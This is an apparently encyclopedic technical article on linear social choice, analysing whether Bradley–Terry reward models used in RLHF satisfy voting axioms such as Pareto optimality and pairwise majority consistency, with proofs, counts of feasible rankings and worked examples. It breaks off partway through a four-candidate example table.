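# Linear social choice: voting axioms for candidates described by features

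## From a list of candidates to points in a feature space

Linear social choice is a branch of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. The candidates are points in a space of numerical features. Each voter ranks them by a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and the collective result must also be a linear score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, which examines whether the usual way of training language models on human judgements combines those judgements soundly when people disagree.

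### Voting rules and axioms

In the classical setting, every voter ranks all the candidates on a fixed list. These rankings together form the profile. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a result, here a single ranking of the candidates.

Five voters rank three candidates, where a ≻ b means "a is better than b". Three voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter places below it. Candidate a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2, so the result is b ≻ a ≻ c. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals a candidate beats in head-to-head majority votes. Candidate a beats both others by three votes to two, and b beats c by five to zero, so the same ballots produce a ≻ b ≻ c, with a as the winner instead of b.

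Social choice theorists mostly settle such disputes by writing down general properties that a good rule ought to have, called axioms, and proving which rules have them, rather than by arguing over single elections. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) defines axioms as properties of rules, which theorists use to characterise particular rules and to prove that some desirable properties cannot hold together. An axiom covers every possible profile, so a single counterexample shows that a rule fails it.

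The small election illustrates the two axioms that matter most for what follows. Pareto optimality requires a rule to rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does. All five voters put b above c, and so do both rules. Pairwise majority consistency requires a rule to return a ranking whenever a majority of voters agrees with it on every pair. In this election that ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c. Copeland's rule returns it but the Borda count doesn't, so the Borda count fails the second axiom.

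### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for making a pre-trained language model behave as people want. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function r that assigns a number to any prompt-response pair. In voting terms, each prompt-response pair is a candidate and the annotators are the voters.

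*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, derives the canonical reward model from the Bradley–Terry model of choice. That model makes the chance of preferring a to b a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr[a \succ b] = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Fitting means choosing the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable (maximum likelihood). Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into minimising a sum of penalties. An annotator who preferred a to b contributes

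$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}\right)$$

to the sum. The penalty is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing.

When annotators disagree, the fit converts the split in their choices into a difference in reward. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer a to b and nothing else constrains the two rewards, the best fit puts a's reward above b's by ln(70/30), about 0.85. A 99-to-1 split gives a difference of about 4.6. The model treats the 30 choices for b as the noise expected when two rewards are that close, rather than as the choices of people with a different view.

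The developer then trains the language model against the fitted reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected reward of the language model's own responses, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. These responses are new text that no annotator has compared, and they change during training, so a table of scores for the compared responses would not include them. The reward model can score them because it works from features, typically a long vector of numbers that a language model computes for any prompt and response.

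### The mismatch with classical axioms

Ordinary voting theory has no counterpart to that last step. Ge and colleagues point out that classical axioms assume every relevant candidate appears on the ballots. A reward model starts from preferences over a fairly small set of candidates, described by their features, and has to extend them to all the rest. It uses a restricted family of functions in which the same few parameters determine every candidate's score, so one candidate's score can't be raised without affecting others.

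A second mismatch concerns what the votes represent. Maximum likelihood belongs to a tradition, going back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, that treats each vote as an imperfect reading of an objectively correct ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) surveys a large statistical literature showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. But two annotators may disagree about a response because they hold different values, and then there may be no shared correct ranking for their votes to approximate. Ge and colleagues argue that axioms are the better test in that case. This doesn't by itself count against the Bradley–Terry fit, since a method designed for noisy votes can still aggregate real disagreement well, and whether it does can be proved or refuted.

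### The formal model

Let C be a set of m candidates and let there be n voters. Each candidate c has a feature vector $x_c$, a list of d numbers, and the feature space $\mathbb{R}^d$ contains all such vectors, including those of candidates that nobody has yet listed. A parameter vector θ, also in $\mathbb{R}^d$, gives each feature a weight. It defines a linear reward through the inner product:

$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c\rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}$$

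A voter with parameter vector θ prefers a to b exactly when $\langle\theta, x_a - x_b\rangle > 0$. The preference depends only on the direction of the difference vector $x_a - x_b$, because multiplying that vector by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the inner product.

For each pair of candidates a and b, a flat boundary at right angles to their difference vector divides the space of parameter vectors into a half where a scores higher and a half where b does. Together, these boundaries divide the space into wedge-shaped regions, and all θ inside a region produce the same ranking of C. A θ on a boundary leaves some pair tied, and Ge and colleagues call it degenerate. A ranking is feasible if some non-degenerate θ produces it.

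Each voter i has an unknown parameter vector $\theta_i$ and submits the ranking $\sigma_i$ that it induces, so every ballot is feasible by assumption. Complete rankings are a simplification, since in practice each annotator compares a handful of pairs. Ge and colleagues note that this simplification only strengthens their negative results, because a method that fails with full ballots fails despite having more information than it normally would.

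An example in Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a set of slides by one of Ge's co-authors, shows how features tie candidates together. There are three features and five candidates:

| Candidate | Feature vector |
|---|---|
| A | (20, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 20, 0) |
| C | (0, 10, 10) |
| D | (0, 0, 1) |
| E | (1, 0, 0) |

Suppose a voter ranks A ≻ B ≻ C. A ≻ B implies that $\theta_1 > \theta_2$, and B ≻ C implies that $20\theta_2 > 10\theta_2 + 10\theta_3$, hence $\theta_2 > \theta_3$. So $\theta_1 > \theta_3$, and this voter must prefer E to D. In an ordinary election, the first three places would leave the order of D and E open. Such implications allow the linear model to extend preferences to new candidates, but they also make some rankings impossible.

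Two kinds of rule operate on a profile here. A parameter aggregation rule returns a parameter vector, and this is what a developer needs, because a parameter vector can score anything. A linear rank aggregation rule returns a feasible ranking of the listed candidates. Fitting a linear reward by Bradley–Terry is a rule of the first kind. With $n_{a\succ b}$ for the number of voters who prefer a to b, it chooses the θ that minimises

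$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a\succ b}\,\ln\left(1+e^{\,r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)}\right)$$

Replacing the logarithmic penalty with another function of the reward difference gives the wider family of loss-based rules. Sometimes the loss has no minimum. For instance, if all the voters agree on everything, scaling θ up always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss further. Ge and colleagues then take as output any feasible ranking whose parameter vectors give losses arbitrarily close to the infimum.

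Converting between the two kinds of rule is easy. Sorting the candidates by reward turns θ into a ranking, with ties broken so that the ranking is feasible. Solving a linear program turns a ranking into a θ, with the constraint $r_\theta(a) \ge r_\theta(b) + 1$ for each a ranked directly above b. The program has a solution exactly when the ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues work mostly with rankings, because the axioms they study concern only the order of the listed candidates.

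The conversion loses information, though. In Micha's example, the parameter vectors (3, 2, 1) and (12, 2, 1) both rank the five candidates A, B, C, E, D. A sixth candidate at (0, 5, 0) would score 10 under either vector, while E scores 3 under the first and 12 under the second. The first vector therefore ranks the new candidate above E, and the second ranks it below. An axiom about only the listed candidates can't distinguish two rewards that rank them identically, even though those rewards may disagree about a new response.

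### Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency

A linear rank aggregation rule satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) if, whenever every voter prefers a to b, the output ranks a above b. Every standard voting method satisfies PO in the classical setting, and it is hard to think of a reason to overrule a unanimous electorate.

The candidates' positions never force a rule to violate PO, because any single voter's ballot is a feasible ranking that respects everything the voters agree on. Ranking by a weighted average of the $\theta_i$ also satisfies PO, since if $\langle\theta_i, x_a - x_b\rangle$ is positive for every voter, it is positive for the average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses such an average as its utilitarian standard and justifies it with Harsanyi's theorem of 1955. By that theorem, a collective preference that obeys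 the axioms of expected utility, and is indifferent wherever all individuals are, must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. A rule that works from ballots can't compute this average directly, because a ranking determines only the region in which $\theta_i$ lies, not its length.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires a rule to return the PMC ranking whenever one exists and is feasible. A ranking σ is a PMC ranking for a profile if, for every pair of candidates a and b, σ places a above b exactly when more than half of the voters do. A profile has at most one PMC ranking, and it may have none because majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, if three voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, each candidate loses to another by two votes to one. The feasibility condition has no classical counterpart. It is needed because majority preferences can form a ranking that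 no linear reward produces, even when every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward.

PMC is more open to dispute of the two. Some respectable voting methods, including the Borda count, fail it. It also ignores the size of majorities, so a 51 per cent majority on one pair counts as much as a 99 per cent majority on another.

### Why linear rewards

The usual defence of linearity is based on how developers build reward models. In the construction described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a pre-trained language model reads the prompt and the response, its last layer produces a vector of d numbers at the final position, and a d × 1 matrix maps that vector, the embedding of the text, to a single score. If the developer keeps the embedding fixed and trains only the final matrix, the reward is exactly linear in the embedding. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement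 Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set up the problem this way, with a known feature function obtained by removing the last layer of the pre-trained model, and Ge and colleagues follow them.

In practice, developers often train the whole network. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) describes fine-tuning a large language model as the usual way to build a reward model. The experiments in *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) indicate that fine-tuning, though it takes a lot of compute, can beat a reward trained on reused embeddings when the annotations are rich and clear. After fine-tuning, the score is still linear in the final embedding, but the comparisons have helped to shape that embedding. In voting terms, the ballots have changed the candidates' positions, whereas in the framework those positions are fixed before anyone votes.

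The architecture also supports only half of the assumption. It explains why the collective reward is linear, but gives no reason to think that each annotator's own preferences are linear in the same d features, which the model needs too. Ge and colleagues assume this by supposing that the feature space is rich enough to capture every voter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* likewise calls linear individual utilities its central assumption, and describes it as standard in theoretical work on RLHF. That description of the literature is fair, but it is hardly evidence that people's preferences are linear.

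### Principles as voters

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) keeps the mathematics but treats written principles as the voters. Some developers ask annotators which of two responses is more helpful, more honest or more harmless, rather than which they like better. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model instead makes such comparisons using a written list of principles. Each principle then orders the responses as a voter would. Under PO, a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another should get the higher reward.

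On this reading, linearity rests on the Linear Representation Hypothesis, the claim that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a model's embedding space. Researchers who study the internals of language models have found the hypothesis useful in practice. It is more plausible for a concept like "harmless" than for all of a particular annotator's preferences, which is probably the best argument for using principles as voters instead of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy also argue that with many human raters, unanimity on a comparison is unlikely and PO rarely applies, whereas three or four principles will agree fairly often. A developer can easily judge the same pair of responses by several principles, and so collect the full set of votes.

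PMC is less suitable here. Two of three principles make a majority, so helpfulness and honesty could outvote harmlessness on every pair where they agree, and few people who write a constitution for a model would want that. Weighting the principles reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since any principle with more than half of the weight determines the result.

Hollender and Kraiczy let the alternatives be all the points of $\mathbb{R}^d$ rather than a finite list, and each voter supplies a finite set of comparisons, which need not cover every pair. They use the whole space because a reward model has to score responses outside its training data, and a guarantee restricted to the training data would not cover most of its use.

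### The same axioms without features

Researchers began studying fitted rewards axiomatically before the linear model was introduced. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) examined maximum likelihood as a voting rule when researchers were already using it to make decisions for groups. In one project on kidney exchange, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the researchers fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. Pooling treats the answers as if they all came from one person who makes random errors. Noothigattu and colleagues called this a leap of faith, which led them to examine how the resulting rule behaves.

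In the model studied by Noothigattu and colleagues, candidates have no features, and each has its own utility, which can be fitted without changing the others. The data are counts of how often each candidate beat each other one. These counts may differ from pair to pair, which makes unanimity awkward to define. Suppose a beats b 100 times, b beats c once, c beats a once, and there are no other comparisons. A rule that always ranked the winner of a pair at least as high as the loser would have to rank all three equally, despite the hundred votes for a over b. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore apply the axiom only when a beats b more often than it loses to b and, against every third candidate, a wins more often than b does and loses less often. The fitted utility of a must then be at least that of b.

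Maximum likelihood satisfies this axiom for the Bradley–Terry model and a large class of similar models. Suppose the best fit gave b a higher utility than a. Swapping their utilities, with all others unchanged, would improve the fit to the comparisons between a and b, since a won most of them. It would also improve the fit to the comparisons with third candidates, because a's stronger record would now go with the higher utility. The swap would therefore raise the likelihood, which contradicts the assumption that the original fit was the best.

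PMC fails even in this free setting. In the paper's example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority order is a ≻ b ≻ c, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives a the utility 0, b about 0.32 and c about −1.26, which puts b first. The lopsided win over c raises b's utility above a's. Such cases aren't rare. When Noothigattu and colleagues sampled uniformly from three-candidate datasets with a consistent majority order, the Bradley–Terry fit broke that order in 16.6 per cent of them. They described this as a trade-off rather than a pathology, with respect for one strong preference overriding a weak majority elsewhere. Their counterexample relies on unequal numbers of comparisons, eleven for one pair and five for each of the others, but Ge and colleagues later showed that a linear Bradley–Terry fit violates PMC even when every pair gets the same number.

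The contrast is sharper for PO. The 2020 proof swaps two utilities and keeps the rest fixed, which may be impossible when candidates share features. Suppose three candidates sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, so that their rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. The last two rewards can be swapped only if θ = 0, which makes all three equal. The argument for PO therefore doesn't apply here, and Ge and colleagues proved that its conclusion also fails when the rewards have to be linear.

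## Which rankings and winners a linear reward can produce

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the smallest example of what linearity rules out. Candidates a, b and c have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight on it gives c ≻ b ≻ a, a negative weight gives the reverse, and a weight of zero leaves all three tied. The other four of the six possible rankings without ties are infeasible, so b can never rank strictly first or last.

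A linear reward can produce more rankings when there are more features. The number of feasible rankings depends almost entirely on the number of candidates and features, while which candidates can win depends on their positions in feature space.

### Counting feasible rankings

With two features, the candidates are points in a plane and the ranking depends only on the direction of θ. Padrol and Philippe (2021), in *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations*, describe each ranking as a sweep. A line perpendicular to θ moves across the plane in the direction of θ and meets the candidates in order from lowest reward to highest. As θ turns, two candidates swap places whenever it crosses a direction that gives them equal rewards. After half a turn, every pair has swapped exactly once and the ranking has reversed. Four candidates form 6 pairs, so a full turn produces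 12 swaps and 12 rankings, out of 24 possible. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, which gives 90 rankings out of 3,628,800.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, solved the problem for any number of features. His illustration was an art judge who scores paintings by a weighted average of their attributes, which is exactly how a linear voter behaves. In d dimensions the pairwise boundaries are hyperplanes through the origin, and the regions between them are cones, one for each feasible ranking. Write Q(m, d) for the number of cones when m candidates lie in general position, meaning that their positions involve no special coincidences. Then

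$$Q(m+1,d) = Q(m,d) + m\,Q(m,d-1), \qquad Q(m,1)=Q(2,d)=2 \quad (m \ge 2).$$

The recurrence comes from adding one candidate to a list of m. The new candidate forms a pair with each of the others, which adds m boundaries. Each new boundary is a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the old boundaries cut into Q(m, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old cone in two. No two new boundaries meet inside an old cone, because if θ ties the new candidate with both a and b, it also ties a with b and so lies on an old boundary. In the plane, for example, three candidates give six wedges. A fourth candidate adds three lines of two rays each, and each ray splits one wedge, so there are 6 + 3 × 2 = 12 wedges.

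Smith (2014), who rediscovered the recurrence in a self-published paper, tabulates its values. For ten candidates they are:

| Features (d) | Feasible rankings | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.048% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.52% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15.4% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43.4% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

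As in the last row, every ranking is feasible whenever there are at most d + 1 candidates in general position. The m − 1 difference vectors between neighbours in the desired ranking are then linearly independent, so one can choose any reward gaps and solve for a θ that produces them.

With m = d + 2 candidates, a linear reward can produce a share 1 − 2/m of all rankings, or 80 per cent for ten candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues' statement that most rankings are unavailable once m exceeds d + 1 is therefore too strong, though it becomes true as m grows further. Cover showed that the feasible share equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 tails in m − 2 coin flips, where the coins have probabilities 1/3, 1/4, …, 1/m of landing heads. With 2,000 candidates, the expected number of heads is only about seven, so nearly all the flips are tails and the share is negligible unless d is close to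 m. In an experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues with 2,000 responses and 768 features, a feasible ranking would correspond to at least 1,231 heads.

Special positions can only lower the count. The four corners of a square have no three points in a line, which is all that Cover's definition of general position requires in the plane. But opposite sides are parallel, so some pairs swap at the same moment and only 8 rankings are feasible, where his formula gives 12. Edelman, in *Ordering points by linear functionals*, proved an upper bound that holds for every configuration, and *Valid Orderings of Real Hyperplane Arrangements* (2013) gives a version of it in an equivalent setting, with a proof that it is the best possible:

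$$2\sum_{j\ge 0} c(m,\; m-d+1+2j)$$

Here c(m, k) is the number of permutations of m items that have k cycles. For two features, only c(m, m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 contributes, and the bound is m(m − 1), matching the count from the rotating direction. Ge and colleagues use the cruder bound $m^{O(d)}$, a polynomial in m whose degree is proportional to d, which comes from counting the regions that m(m − 1)/2 hyperplanes can create. For fixed d, m! grows faster than this bound.

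Developers rarely need a complete ranking across prompts, though. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, and nobody asks whether a good answer about tax law should score above a good poem. If there are N prompts with two responses each, the reward only has to get N difference vectors on the right side. An older result that Cover recalls covers this case. Of the $2^N$ possible patterns of answers, a linear reward can reproduce

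$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

provided that the difference vectors are in general position. That is all of them when N is at most d, and exactly half when N = 2d. With 768 features, a linear reward could therefore match any answers at all to 768 such comparisons and half of all patterns for 1,536. For tens of thousands of comparisons the share is again practically zero.

These shares weight every ranking equally, but people are surely more likely to want some rankings than others. If the features capture much of what people care about, the rankings they want will be feasible, or nearly so, far more often than random ones. The shares therefore measure how restrictive the model is, but not how often the restriction matters for a given group of voters.

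### Who can come first

The number of feasible rankings doesn't determine which candidates can come first. Cover gives two arrangements of four candidates in the plane, each with 12 feasible rankings. In one, the candidates are the corners of a quadrilateral, and each comes first for some θ. In the other, three candidates form a triangle around the fourth, and the inner candidate is never first or last.

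In general, a candidate can come strictly first under some linear reward if and only if it is a corner of the candidates' convex hull. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the candidates' feature vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. A corner is a candidate whose feature vector isn't a weighted average of the others.

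One direction takes a single line. Suppose a isn't a corner, so that $x_a = \sum_b \lambda_b x_b$ for some weights $\lambda_b$ on the other candidates. Then for every θ,

$$r_\theta(a) = \sum_{b\neq a} \lambda_b\, r_\theta(b) \le \max_{b\neq a} r_\theta(b),$$

because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. At best a ties for first. For the other direction, if a lies outside the hull of the other candidates, then some hyperplane separates it from that hull, and a θ at right angles to the hyperplane, pointing towards a, gives a the highest reward. Replacing θ with −θ shows that the same condition governs last place.

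When a prompt has only a handful of responses and the embedding has hundreds of features, the condition excludes no candidates, because up to d + 1 candidates in general position are all corners. It can exclude some when there are many candidates compared with the number of features, or when the candidates differ along only a few directions. The number of candidates is very large if they include every response that a language model could write during training.

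Voters with linear rewards face the same restriction, so none of them ranks a candidate inside the hull first. Any candidate that some voter ranks first is a corner, and a linear collective reward can rank it first too. The restriction therefore excludes only candidates that would have to win through second and third places.

### A majority favourite that can't win

Ge and colleagues construct an election in which this happens to the candidate that a majority prefers to every rival. There are three features and seven candidates. Six of them sit at distance 1 from the origin in the positive and negative directions of the three axes. The seventh, a\*, sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The three voters have parameter vectors (1, 2ε, ε), (2ε, 1, ε) and (2ε, ε, 1) for some positive ε below 1/5. With ε = 0.1 the voters' rewards, and the average of the three, are:

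| Candidate | Feature vector | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a\* | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| $c_1^+$ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.467 |
| $c_2^+$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.433 |
| $c_3^+$ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $c_3^-$ | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| $c_2^-$ | (0, −1, 0) | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.433 |
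| $c_1^-$ | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.467 |

Each voter has a different favourite among the three positive candidates and ranks a\* second. So a\* beats each positive candidate by two votes to one and each negative candidate unanimously. The other majorities are also consistent, so in an ordinary election majority voting would give the complete ranking a\* ≻ $c_1^+$ ≻ $c_2^+$ ≻ $c_3^+$ ≻ $c_3^-$ ≻ $c_2^-$ ≻ $c_1^-$.

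No linear reward produces it. The reward of a\* is a quarter of $\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3$, which is at most three quarters of the largest $|\theta_i|$. One of the six candidates on the axes always has a reward equal to the largest $|\theta_i|$, so it outscores a\* unless θ is zero. a\* lies in the hull of these candidates because it is the weighted average of $c_1^+$, $c_2^+$, $c_3^+$ and $c_1^-$ with weights 3/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8.

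In a reward model, for example, the three features might measure how far an answer to a contested question reflects each of three viewpoints. Suppose each annotator ranks the answer that argues for their own view first and a balanced answer second, and two thirds of them prefer the balanced answer to any given one-sided answer. A linear reward must still score some other answer higher than the balanced one, so training a language model to maximise that reward would not make it settle on the balanced answer.

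Because the majority ranking isn't feasible, pairwise majority consistency imposes no constraint in this election, and a rule can satisfy the axiom while placing a\* anywhere below first.

Whether the voters have lost something is less obvious than it looks. If their utilities really are the linear rewards in the table, then a\* has a lower average than any of the three positive candidates, and the averaged parameter vector puts it fourth. The same holds for other ways of weighting the voters, at least as far as first place is concerned, because every weighted total of linear utilities is another linear reward. A utilitarian should therefore be untroubled by the hull condition. Someone who cares about majorities should be troubled, and so should someone who cares about the worst-off voter, since a\* gives every voter 0.325 while each rival leaves some voter with 0.2 or less. (That comparison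 relies on the lengths of the parameter vectors in the example, and the ballots don't reveal those.)

How often compromise responses lie inside the hull is also an open question. A text that balances three views needn't have an embedding between those of three partisan texts. If one direction in the embedding tracks balance itself, the balanced text can lie outside the hull along that direction and win. Adding one feature may be enough to make this possible. Cover pointed out that ranking points by their distance from an ideal point is the same as ranking them linearly after adding half the squared length of each feature vector as a further feature. In the seven-candidate election, that feature is 3/32 for a\* and 1/2 for everyone else, so a negative weight on it puts a\* first. Smith notes that distance rankings can put a candidate in the middle of a triangle first, but still not last.

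### Testing whether a set of orderings is possible

Counting and pictures don't help much with hundreds of features, but a computer can settle any particular case quickly. Let R be a set of required orderings, each a pair (a, b) in which a must score above b. R is linearly realizable if a single linear reward satisfies all of them. The linear program that turns a ranking into a θ works for any such set. Ge and colleagues look for a θ with

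$$\langle\theta, x_a - x_b\rangle \ge 1 \quad\text{for every } (a,b)\in R.$$

The program has d unknowns and one constraint per required pair, and standard software solves it efficiently. The constraints require gaps of at least 1 because linear programs can't handle strict inequalities like "greater than zero". This doesn't affect whether a solution exists, since any θ that makes all the gaps positive can be scaled up until the smallest gap is 1. A solution may leave some pair outside R tied, but a tiny adjustment to θ breaks the tie and keeps the required gaps positive.

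The choice of R determines what the program tests. If the test is whether a complete ranking is feasible, R needs only the pairs of adjacent candidates. If the test is whether a can come first, R contains (a, b) for each rival b. Voting rules that search among feasible rankings run the program many times with different choices of R.

In the example with three candidates on a line, suppose R requires b ≻ c and c ≻ a. The constraints become −θ ≥ 1 and 2θ ≥ 1, and no θ satisfies both.

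All this assumes that the features are known. It is much harder to start with a collection of rankings and determine whether some placement of the candidates would produce it. Padrol and Philippe report that this is NP-hard even in the plane, when the collection is the full sequence of rankings that a rotating direction should pass through. So a developer can easily verify that a ranking is infeasible for known features, but shouldn't expect an equally easy way to design features that make a given list of rankings possible.

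### Proving that no linear reward exists

When the program has no solution, there is always a short proof of that fact, which anyone can check by adding up vectors. Nasipuri and colleagues obtain it from Gordan's theorem, a nineteenth-century result about systems of linear inequalities. Applied to a set R of required pairs, the theorem guarantees that exactly one of the following is true:

- some θ satisfies $\langle\theta, x_a-x_b\rangle > 0$ for every (a, b) in R;
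- there are weights $\mu_{ab} \ge 0$, not all zero, with $\sum_{(a,b)\in R}\mu_{ab}(x_a - x_b) = 0$.

The two conditions can't both hold, because taking the inner product of θ with the weighted sum would then give a positive number on one side and zero on the other. It is harder to prove that one of them must hold. The proof uses the same separation argument as the hull condition, applied to the difference vectors and the origin.

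Nasipuri and colleagues read the weights as a flow through a network. Each required pair (a, b) is a pipe from a to b that carries an amount $\mu_{ab}$. The net flow $\nu_a$ of a candidate is what leaves it minus what enters it. Grouping the sum by candidates turns the condition into

$$\sum_a \nu_a\, x_a = 0,$$

and they call a non-zero flow with this property feature-balanced. The required orderings are linearly realizable exactly when no feature-balanced flow exists.

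For b ≻ c and c ≻ a on the line, sending 2 units from b to c and 1 unit from c to a gives net flows of 2 for b, −1 for c and −1 for a. Multiplying by the features gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 0, so the flow is balanced and the two orderings are incompatible. In the seven-candidate election, a balanced flow sends 3/8 from a\* to $c_1^+$, 1/4 to $c_2^+$, 1/4 to $c_3^+$ and 1/8 to $c_1^-$. The net flow out of a\* is 1, and the features cancel because these weights express a\* as an average of the other four. No linear reward can therefore satisfy these four majority preferences together, however it ranks the other seventeen pairs. By Carathéodory's theorem, a certificate never needs more than d + 1 pairs, which is four with three features.

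Flows also show how the linear obstruction relates to the classical one, a majority cycle. Suppose the required pairs contain the cycle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a. Sending one unit around it gives every candidate a net flow of zero, which is balanced whatever the candidates' positions, so no choice of features makes these pairs linearly realizable. The seven-candidate election has no cycle. Its net flows are nonzero and cancel only because of the candidates' positions, so different features could remove the obstruction. With at most d + 1 candidates in general position, nonzero net flows cannot cancel, so cycles are the only obstruction. Nasipuri and colleagues first discard enough majority preferences to break every cycle, which is why they can conclude that every profile is linearly realizable for such candidates.

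If the voters are linear, each must disagree with at least one of the pairs that carry flow. Otherwise that voter's own θ would satisfy all of those pairs, which is impossible by Gordan's theorem. In the seven-candidate election, voter 1 rejects a\* ≻ $c_1^+$, voter 2 rejects a\* ≻ $c_2^+$ and voter 3 rejects a\* ≻ $c_3^+$. Majority preferences, unlike unanimous ones, can therefore be impossible for a linear reward to satisfy together. This takes at least three preferences, because fewer than half of the voters reject any one of them, so with only two, some voter would accept both.

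## Which rules satisfy the axioms on a fixed list

With linear voters, some feasible ranking always satisfies Pareto optimality (PO), and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) never requires an infeasible ranking. So each axiom can always be met, and a rule that violates one does so because of how it picks a reward.

Ge and colleagues proved that the usual way of picking a feasible ranking violates both Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC). Rules that use only which candidate the majority prefers in each pair can satisfy PMC but cannot satisfy PO. A rule that searches through the feasible rankings can satisfy both.

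### Loss-based rules

Let ℓ(x) be the penalty that a loss-based rule charges when the candidate that a voter likes less leads by x. Ge and colleagues show that the rule fails both PO and PMC if ℓ meets two conditions:

- some value of x has a lower penalty than x = 0, so that leaving everything tied isn't already optimal;
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley–Terry penalty ln(1 + eˣ), the exponential penalty eˣ and the hinge penalty max(0, 1 + x) all meet both conditions. The first condition excludes penalties like max(0, x), for which θ = 0 gives zero loss and every ranking counts as optimal. The second excludes a constant penalty of 1 for each disagreement. Convexity is a natural restriction in practice because a convex loss has no local minima, other than global ones, where an optimiser could get stuck.

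The proof starts with three candidates in the plane, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority of voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and the rest rank them in reverse. If the majority is a suitable size, every best fit has a positive weight on the first feature and a limited weight on the second.

Next, each candidate gets a near-duplicate. The copies a′ and b′ lie a small distance ε to the left of the originals, and c′ lies at (−ε, δε) for some δ between 0 and 1. If ε were zero, the total loss would be four times the old loss plus a constant, so the best fit would stay the same. By continuity, it barely changes when ε is small. If δ is small enough, this fit scores c′ below c, because the decrease of ε in the first feature outweighs the increase of δε in the second. But the voters can all prefer c′ to c, since the minority dislike the first feature and the majority can care so much about the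 second that its small increase matters more to them. The result then contradicts a unanimous vote. It also violates PMC, because the majority's complete ranking is feasible and the rule doesn't return it.

Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof uses an incorrect parameter vector at this point, and that the theorem holds once this is corrected. The proof gives the majority voters the vector (1, 1), under which c′ has a reward of (δ − 1)ε. This is negative, so these voters would rank c above c′ and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. The vector (1, 2/δ) repairs the proof because it gives c′ a reward of ε and leaves the rest of the majority's ranking unchanged.

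### A four-candidate example

Hollender and Kraiczy observe that duplicating a single candidate is enough. The following example, worked out here for the Bradley–Terry penalty, keeps a, b and c and adds only c′ = ε(−1, 0.5). Two voters have the parameter vector (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0).

| Candidate | Feature vector | Two voters at (1, 4) | One voter at (−1, 0) | Bradley–Terry fit, small ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
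| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.876 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.521 |
| c′ | (−ε, ε/2) | ε | ε | −0.273ε |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

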